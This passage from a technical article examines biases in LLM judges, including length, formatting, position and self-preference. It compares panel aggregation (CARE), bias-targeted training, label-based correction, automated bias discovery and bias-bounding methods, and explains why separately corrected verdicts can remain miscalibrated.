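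The separation worked in a test with artificial judges, where length was easier to isolate because few of the judges responded to it. The researchers added two simple programs to a panel, one of which scored answers by their length. That program had a weight of 0.74 on the second direction and 0.10 on the quality direction. Gemma-3-1B also had a large weight on the second direction, at 0.60, while most of the other language models and both human raters had weights close to zero.

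### How much CARE improves on averaging

The main experiments used 11 to 20 small models as judges, each with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On all six scoring datasets, CARE-SVD had a lower average error than majority vote or plain averaging. Its largest improvement over majority vote was on UltraFeedback, where its error was 26.8% lower than majority vote's and 9.2% lower than averaging's.

The paper also reports an overall improvement of 17.4% over averaging and 12.8% over majority vote. These figures come from adding up raw errors on scales of different lengths, so one dataset with scores from 0 to 100 dominates them. Calculating the improvement for each dataset and then averaging gives about 15% over averaging and 18% over majority vote, so the gain is real, but the larger gain is over majority vote rather than averaging.

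Six other datasets had two-way labels, such as which of two answers people preferred. These are the accuracies on four of them:

| Dataset | Majority vote | Averaging | CARE-SVD | CARE-Tensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 51.7% | 55.1% | 58.0% | 56.4% |
| PKU-Better | 70.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 62.6% | 63.4% | 54.3% | 69.5% |
| Summaries | 60.0% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 81.4% |

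CARE-Tensor beat averaging on all six datasets, but CARE-SVD did worse than averaging on three. Using the wrong version can therefore make the results worse, and a user would need some labelled items to choose between them. The estimation itself uses no labels, but the researchers chose the method's settings by their performance on a held-out 15% of each dataset, which evidently required labels.

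Most of these datasets measure quality by human ratings. If people and judges both reward length, CARE can match the human ratings better without removing the preference for length.

CARE allows for several confounders at once, so it fits ordinary verdicts better than a correction for one named bias does. But the confounders it finds may not match named biases. In a set of peer reviews, one was associated with longer reviews and simpler sentences, and another with shorter reviews and more complex sentences. CARE-SVD also treats the confounders' influences as additive, so it has no term for a judge that rewards length more when an answer is well formatted.

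The researchers tested resistance to known biases by adding either decorative formatting or a fake citation to answers. Formatting changed CARE's combined scores by an average of 0.38 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.51 for plain averaging. Fake citations changed the scores by 0.23 with CARE and 0.33 with plain averaging. Each test added only one feature, so the results don't show how CARE handles an answer with both.

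### Training against a list of biases

A developer with only one judge can train it to resist several biases at once. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) first built a test covering 12 biases, including length, formatting, sycophancy, position, emotional tone, fake citations, overconfident style and mentions of the writer's race or gender.

They started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For most of the biases, a language model rewrote the pair to put the misleading feature in the worse answer and weaken it in the better one. The main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong after the change. Some of the results before any new training were:

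| Judge | Length | Formatting | Sycophancy | Position | All biases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% | 26.9% | 45.8% | 22.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% | 50.3% | 15.5% | 38.5% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% | 13.7% | – | 11.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 38.2% | 35.2% | 19.8% | – | 23.3% |

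The last two are reward models, so the position test does not apply to them. Both were about 83% accurate on the original pairs, but one was twice as sensitive to the added features. Auto-J-13B is a language model trained specifically to judge, so this training does not by itself make a judge less biased.

These percentages also include changes that have little to do with bias. Across all its tests, the Skywork model's judgements changed from right to wrong 288 times and from wrong to right 243 times, a difference that could be due to chance. For Auto-J-13B the counts were 1,149 and 201, which is clear evidence that the added features made its judgements less accurate.

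Zhou and colleagues then trained judges on preference pairs in which the rejected answer had one of the misleading features. They trained prompted judges with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, and reward models with contrastive learning, which widens the gap between the scores of better and worse answers. They report that the training reduced the biases and largely preserved the judges' general ability.

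The choice of training pairs creates a risk of overcorrection. If formatting appears only in rejected answers, a reward model can always reduce its training loss by penalising formatting more heavily, even after it has stopped favouring formatting. Including ordinary pairs in which the well-formatted answer is sometimes better would limit this penalty. The test could not reveal such overcorrection because, like the one by Yin and colleagues, it puts most misleading features in the worse answer.

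The test may also underestimate biases that other judges share with Gemini 2.5 Pro. After the rewriting, the researchers had Gemini compare the two answers again and dropped any pair for which its choice no longer matched the human one. Only 291 of the 500 length pairs remained. This filter removed pairs whose quality had really changed, but also any pair in which the misleading feature led Gemini to choose the wrong answer.

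A bias detector reads the judge's verdict and reasoning and, if it finds a bias, sends back a critique so that the judge can reconsider. It does not change the judge itself. RBD-8B, the outside critic in the study by Yin and colleagues, is one such detector. It improved results on verbosity but reduced consistency between the two orders.

### One added bias per test item

Zhou and colleagues used test items with one added bias each, as did Yin and colleagues when they tested RBD-8B. A judge can do well on such items and still fail when biases combine. Suppose one answer is better by 1.0 in log-odds, and a trained judge still favours longer answers by 0.6 and better-formatted ones by 0.5. The better answer wins by 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 if the worse answer is only longer, and by 0.5 if it is only better formatted. If the worse answer is both, the sum is −0.1 and the worse answer wins. A judge that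 always returned its more probable verdict would get a perfect score on both single-bias tests and fail every time on the combination.

A test item with one added bias can already contain others. Zhou and colleagues partly allowed for this by limiting differences in length when they tested other biases. But in one test, they always put the better answer first and inserted the phrase "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers to make the second look like a correction. Qwen3-8B changed only 7.1% of its correct verdicts, the lowest figure among the 11 prompted judges. It also had the second-highest sensitivity to position, at 45.8%. Its preference for the first answer may have masked the effect of the phrase, and training that removed the position bias could make the judge more vulnerable to the phrase.

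Testing every pair of the 12 biases would involve 66 combinations, and testing every subset would involve 4,096. A developer could start with features that often occur together, such as length and formatting, making each one appear as often in the better answer as in the worse one.

### What each approach needs in advance

| Approach | List of biases | Human labels | Judges whose errors differ |
|---|---|---|---|
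| Panel | Not needed | Needed only to check the result | Needed |
| CARE | Not needed | Needed in practice to choose settings | Needed, with different sensitivities to each confounder |
| Training on biased examples | Needed | Needed for the preference pairs | Not needed |

A detector such as RBD-8B also depends on a list of known biases, because it is trained on particular ones. A list is therefore hard to avoid for a developer with a single judge. A developer with many judges can do without one, but has to find out whether the judges make different errors, which is hard to tell from their verdicts alone. If the judges disagree, at least one is wrong, but if they agree, they may all be right or may share a bias, and the developer needs a label from outside the panel to tell which.

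## Why separately corrected verdicts can still be miscalibrated

A judge's verdicts can still be miscalibrated after tests have measured each known bias and corrections have brought its average effect to about zero. A developer might assume that the corrected verdicts are right as often as the judge's confidence implies.

Correcting each bias separately does not ensure that a judge's verdicts are calibrated, because a judge with no bias at all can still be overconfident. This is easy to miss because good judges already do well on tests of single biases. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored above 95% on three of the seven biases that Yin and colleagues tested, before they corrected anything. Even if the developer has also compared confidence with accuracy over a large set of verdicts and found that they match, a particular verdict can still be miscalibrated if biases were offsetting one another,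 if they interact, if conditions have changed since the tests, or if the list of biases was incomplete.

### Biases that offset each other

Suppose two answers are equally good, so an unbiased judge would choose each with a probability of 50%. Answer A is longer, which adds 0.8 to the log-odds in its favour. A also comes from the judge's own model family, which this judge penalises, subtracting 0.6. In the additive model the sum is 0.2, which gives A a 55% chance of winning. A correction that removes the length bias exactly leaves −0.6, which lowers A's chance to 35% and increases the error from 5 percentage points to 15.

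Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Evaluation of Large Language Models from a Causal Perspective*, give a general form of this arithmetic. Their subject is the redesign of benchmarks, but the formula applies to any estimate. If ε is the original error and Δ is the change that a new procedure makes to it, the average squared error becomes

E[(ε + Δ)²] = E[ε²] + 2Cov(ε, Δ) + 2E[ε]E[Δ] + E[Δ²].

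With an initial error of ε = 0.2 and a change of Δ = −0.8, the squared error rises from 0.04 to 0.04 − 0.32 + 0.64 = 0.36. A change helps only if it counteracts the total error, which is the sum of all the biases.

The covariance term matters when the developer corrects many pairs at once. Suppose the judge's family wrote exactly one answer in every pair. If it wrote the longer answer, the biases oppose each other and the squared error is 0.04. If it wrote the shorter one, the biases add up to 1.4 and the squared error is 1.96. Correcting the length bias leaves a squared error of 0.36 in both cases. The correction therefore reduces the average squared error unless the biases oppose each other in more than five-sixths of the pairs. That could happen if the judge's family nearly always writes the longer answer, but it isn't a general reason to leave biases uncorrected.

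Correcting both biases returns A's chance to 50% if the developer knows about both and has estimated them accurately. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.3 in log-odds and the errors are independent, the combined correction has a standard error of 0.42. A corrected confidence of 80% then has a 95% range of about 64% to 90%.

### Joint corrections in epidemiology

Epidemiologists face the same problem in observational studies, where people may drop out, misreport their illnesses and differ in ways that nobody measured. *Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes one solution. Researchers decide which biases are likely, and use expert knowledge or validation studies to give each one a range of plausible sizes. Thousands of times, they draw a size for each bias from its range and recalculate the result, producing a spread of corrected estimates.

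*Application of Probabilistic Multiple-Bias Analyses to a Cohort- and a Case-Control Study*, which examines the Pandemrix influenza vaccine and narcolepsy, shows how much the results of correcting for single biases can differ. In a group of Finnish children, the original analysis estimated that the rate of narcolepsy was 13.78 times as high after vaccination. Correcting only for errors in identifying the disease lowered this ratio to about 5.5, while correcting only for age raised it to 17.7. Correcting for all the recognised biases together gave 6.06, with a range of 2.49 to 15.1.

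*Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) compared separate and joint corrections in a simulation where the true effect was known. The simulation was modelled on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma and included five sources of bias. The uncorrected estimate was off by 53% of the true effect. Correcting for a single bias left it off by 50–60% in four of the five cases. In the fifth, correcting only for misreported asthma reversed the estimate's direction and left it off by nearly five times the true effect. Correcting for all five biases together reduced the error to 5%.

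The simulation was a favourable test, because the researchers knew which biases were in the data. On the real data, the separate and joint corrections gave only slightly different results. Joint analysis also needs information from outside the main data, because researchers can't estimate the size of each bias from that data alone. They can't repeat a child's infancy to get this information, but a developer can easily show an LLM judge the same answers in a different order.

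The result of successive corrections can also depend on their order. *Estimating uncertainty in observational studies of associations between continuous variables* follows the rule of correcting biases in the reverse of the order in which they arose, so it corrects misreporting first, then selection, then confounding. Suppose a developer is correcting a judge's verdicts, and first discards every pair whose verdict changes when the two answers swap positions. A length correction fitted to the remaining pairs will reflect those with a clear winner and may not suit close ones. Wijesuriya and colleagues avoid the problem by correcting all the biases at once.

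### An interaction that averages hide

Correcting every known bias together still fails if the developer has measured only the average effect of each. Imagine a judge that scores one answer at a time and makes these errors:

| | Long answer | Short answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answer | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Another model's answer | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An audit of length finds that long and short answers have the same average error. An audit of self-preference finds the same for the judge's own answers and other models' answers. Neither audit shows the developer anything to correct, yet every score is wrong by half a point. When the judge scores two equally good long answers, its own gets one point more than the other. If the developer has matched the judge's confidence to its overall accuracy, that confidence will be too high for verdicts the extra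 point helped produce and too low for verdicts reached despite it.

The audit's result also depends on the mix of long and short answers. If 70% of the answers from every source are long, the judge's own answers gain 0.2 on average and the others lose 0.2, so the judge seems to have a self-preference of 0.4. If 70% are short, it seems to penalise its own answers by the same amount.

This judge is a made-up example, and its errors cancel perfectly only because all four are the same size. Measured side effects between biases have often been modest, as Soumik found when he corrected his test. But a weaker interaction still causes the same kind of error, only smaller. If self-preference is 0.6 in log-odds for long answers and 0.2 for short ones, a correction of 0.4 leaves an error of 0.2 in each group, or about 5 percentage points in a close contest.

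We don't yet know how large such interactions usually are. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) say in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* that it remains unclear how far biases accumulate when they act together. Tests that add only one bias to each item can't settle this.

### When conditions change

Developers fit a correction to particular questions, answers and models, and then use it on others. Xu and colleagues found that correcting for length helped on LLMBar but not on Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked answers to each question. On Nectar, the correction reduced the share of the two top-ranked answers that the method found from 0.58 to 0.52, because the reference ranking also favoured longer answers. GPT-4 made that ranking, so the ranking may itself be biased towards length. But the correction will also make results worse wherever longer answers really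 are better.

A correction can fail even when the questions stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes "transport failure", where a new model answers the same questions in a different style, which changes how the judge's biases affect its scores. The paper's test checks whether the corrected scores for some of the new model's answers match the reference labels on average. If they don't, the developer should either recalibrate or make no claim about the model's absolute level.

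The difference in a judge's accuracy between the old and new tasks is a poor substitute for that test. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) took functions that convert a judge's scores into probabilities, fitted them in one domain and applied them in another, for 13 judges, eight domains and 1,176 transfers. The accuracy gap had a correlation of only 0.25 with failure (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and for a second generator model the correlation was 0.09. Equal gaps could also lead to opposite outcomes. A judge that is equally accurate on two tasks may therefore still need different confidence figures for them.

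A correction may not suit a different judge either. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, had three small models check whether answers to medical questions advised seeing a doctor. On the same answers, OLMo found this advice more often when the patient's question lacked detail, while Qwen found it less often, and both differences were statistically significant. The researchers fitted no corrections, but one based on either judge's result would have shifted the other's verdicts in the wrong direction.

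### Refitting on local labels

The reply to all this is to collect human labels under the new conditions and refit. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to do this when a judge marks answers as correct or incorrect. They treat the judge like a medical test. Let q₁ be the chance that it accepts a correct answer, and q₀ the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. If a share θ of a model's answers is correct, the judge will accept a share

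p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀), which gives θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the judge accepts 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and the formula corrects this to 50%. Since q₁ and q₀ are estimated from a limited number of human labels, the method also gives a confidence interval that allows for errors in both. In tests on Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials.

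Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. But in their example the judge accepts 30% of answers, which corresponds to a true accuracy of zero, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't go below zero. At a true accuracy of 50%, their formula gives an interval about 18 points wide with 200 labels, and narrowing it to 10 points takes about 640 labels. People could get a 10-point interval without a judge by labelling about 385 of the model's answers directly.

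The judge saves labels only if it is accurate enough. When θ is 50% and q₀ equals q₁, q₀ and q₁ must be at least 85%. None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena reached the required accuracy, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini reached it on AlpacaEval, which was easier for the judge.

The method stays unbiased when the share of correct answers changes, which several older methods do not. But it assumes that q₀ and q₁ stay the same, and a length bias can break that assumption. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 20% of incorrect answers when they are short and 40% when they are long. A labelled sample with equal numbers of each gives an average of 30%, so q₀ = 0.7. Now two models are each right half the time, but one writes only long answers and the other only short ones. With q₁ = 0.9, these are the results:

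| | Long answers | Short answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Share the judge accepts | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| Accuracy after correction | 58% | 42% | 17 points |

The correction has widened a false gap between two equal models, because it divides the gap by 0.6. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this reuse of one set of error rates for several models. It found that even moderate differences in the rates can distort the estimate for a single model, and can distort comparisons between models even more.

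Estimating the error rates separately for long and short answers would fix the error in the example. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a version of its correction that lets a judge's performance vary between groups of answers. But each additional group needs its own labels.

Even a perfect correction of this kind changes only the average, not the individual verdicts. Calculating the chance that a single verdict is right requires θ, the share of answers that are correct, as well as the judge's error rates. If half of a model's answers are correct, an "accept" from the judge with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7 is right 75% of the time. If only a fifth are correct, an "accept" from the same judge is right 43% of the time.

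### Searching for unlisted biases

All these corrections require the developer to already suspect a bias or have labels to detect it. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for new biases automatically. The search begins with seven known biases and a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. A teacher model rewrites the worse answer to include one of the known biases. The judge then compares the pair and explains its choice. When it chooses wrongly, it has to explain its reasoning further, and the teacher checks its explanations for signs of a new bias.

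The teacher then merges similar suggestions and tests each new one on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively correct answers. It rewrites the worse answers there to include the suspected bias. If the judge makes more errors than before, the bias joins the list and the search repeats, up to four times. The results for five of the seven judges were:

| Judge | Biases found | Error rate, original pairs | Average error rate, rewritten pairs |
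|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48 | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 41 | 43.9% | 51.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29 | 41.7% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 19 | 37.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 36.9% | 42.7% |

The discovered biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match the source text word for word. Training two judges on ordinary preference data raised their error rates on another benchmark, from 14.3% to 20.6% for Mistral and from 21.5% to 23.2% for Llama. When the training data also included examples of the discovered biases, the rates were 13.3% and 20.3%.

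The number of confirmed biases is less reliable than it looks. A bias counted as confirmed if errors increased at all, and on about 600 pairs an increase of one or two percentage points could easily be chance. The baseline was also the original answer rather than a neutral rewrite, so a teacher that only made the wrong answer more fluent could have appeared to confirm almost any bias.

Length may also explain the increase in errors. On the dataset used for the search, the rewriting made the worse answers about a third longer and raised Llama's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%. When Lai and colleagues cut those answers back to roughly their original length, the rate fell to 27.9%. Mistral's rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1% after the cut. The researchers conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the increase remained. But most of it disappeared, either because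 length had caused it or because the cut also removed the biased passages.

Some of the biases seem to affect other models too. The researchers built a harder benchmark using ten biases they had found in the smallest judge, and GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time. They had kept only pairs that another model, Qwen3-32B, judged wrongly in both orders, so this figure is a poor guide to GPT-4o's ordinary error rate. But the result suggests that searching for biases in a cheap model can reveal weaknesses in an expensive one.

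A search like this can make the list longer, but can't show that it is complete. One round of searching found 12 biases in Mistral with a quarter of a larger dataset, and 27 with all of it. Three different teachers found 9, 19 and 29 biases in Llama. Lai and colleagues report that discoveries level off after several rounds, but this may only reflect the limit of what one teacher can find in one dataset. CARE doesn't need a list, but it can only separate influences that affect the judges differently.

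### Bounding biases without naming them

Feuer and colleagues take another approach, which is to limit how much any bias can move the scores. They make small changes to the answers in a fixed batch, such as new formatting, and measure the typical change in the whole list of scores, Δ* (a root mean square). They then shrink all the scores towards a central value and add some random noise. The result carries a guarantee that

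P(the scores move by more than τ) ≤ δ,

where the movement comes from a random change of the kind tested, together with the noise. This requires no human labels. It also covers unknown biases, provided that they move the scores no more than the measured ones do.

The standard version of the method requires Δ* to be below τ√(δ/2). For τ = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, two of the values in the paper, the limit is 0.035. If a judge's scores typically move by 0.35, they would have to shrink to less than a tenth of their original spread. The guarantee comes from this shrinking, because the proof sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum.

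This limits what the guarantee can do for a single verdict. Suppose one answer deserves 6 and another deserves 7, but a length bias raises the first to 7.5. Shrinking both scores to a tenth of their distance from 5 gives 5.25 and 5.20. The bias now adds only 0.15 points, as guaranteed, but the worse answer still wins because shrinking reduces real differences in quality by the same proportion. Feuer and colleagues state that the method makes no claim about accuracy. They report correlations of 61–99% with the judge's original rankings, which measure how much of those rankings was preserved, including any biases in them.

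A user might treat such small differences as ties, but that would hide real improvements as well as some biases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) raises a similar risk about corrections that turn moderate differences in quality into ties.

The guarantee also doesn't automatically cover biases that act together. The experiments combined the separately measured sensitivities into a kind of average, and a more cautious option uses the largest. If one feature moves the scores by 0.3 and another by 0.4, the average is about 0.35 and the largest is 0.4, but together the two features could move the scores by 0.7 if they push in the same direction. The developer would have to change both features in the same answer to measure their combined effect.

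### What would support confidence in one verdict

In the earlier example, a person had a single verdict in which position, length, formatting, authorship and the user's opinion all favoured the winner. That person needs to know how often the judge is right in such cases. Measuring this requires a crossed test, in which each feature favours the better answer half the time, in every combination with the others. Five features with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

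Testing the judge on all 32 combinations takes little computation but many labelled verdicts. Checking a confidence of 80% to within 10 points takes about 62 labelled verdicts per combination, or about 2,000 in all. Checking it to within 5 points takes about 250 per combination, or nearly 8,000 in all, while a single check of overall calibration to the same precision needs only 250. Even if the judge were perfectly calibrated, one or two of the 32 checks would probably fail by chance.

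The developer can reduce the number of human labels needed. One label can serve for many versions of the same pair if editing an answer's length and formatting doesn't change its quality. The same label also covers both orders and any opinion from the user, but not a change of author. A well-chosen half of the combinations is enough to estimate every average effect and every interaction between two features, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. The developer would then have to predict the confidence for the other 16 combinations from a statistical model, and would still need labels on ordinary answers to check that results from the edited answers apply to them.

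The labels must also distinguish a good judge from a biased one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proposes comparing the judge with a simple rule that uses only surface features. Suppose people agree with one another on 75% of pairs, and a rule that always picks the longer answer also matches their labels 75% of the time. A judge that scores 75% might have assessed the content or only the length, and agreement with those labels can't show which. A crossed sample avoids this problem because length no longer predicts the better answer. The paper also warns about labels that record how somebody produced an answer instead of what a reader thought of it. In a crossed test, people who don't know which answers were padded should therefore read at least some of them to confirm that the padding added nothing.

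The judge's own explanation is a poor substitute for these checks. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) showed judges the same pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless source labels, or with no labels, and found that the labels substantially influenced the judges' explanations. Judges were less sensitive to the labels when they had to write down evidence from the text before giving any scores.

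Another option is to accept only the judge's confident verdicts. Feuer and colleagues describe an earlier method, Trust or Escalate, which estimates confidence by prompting a model to judge from several perspectives. It passes doubtful pairs to a stronger model or gives no verdict. It can guarantee that the accepted verdicts agree with people at a chosen rate, such as 90%, if it has human-labelled pairs to set the confidence threshold.

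That rate is an average over all the accepted verdicts. Agreement could be 95% on four-fifths of them and 70% on the rest, and the rest might be the cases where length, formatting and the user's opinion all favoured the winner. A separate threshold for each combination of these factors would remove this problem, but each threshold would need its own labelled pairs.
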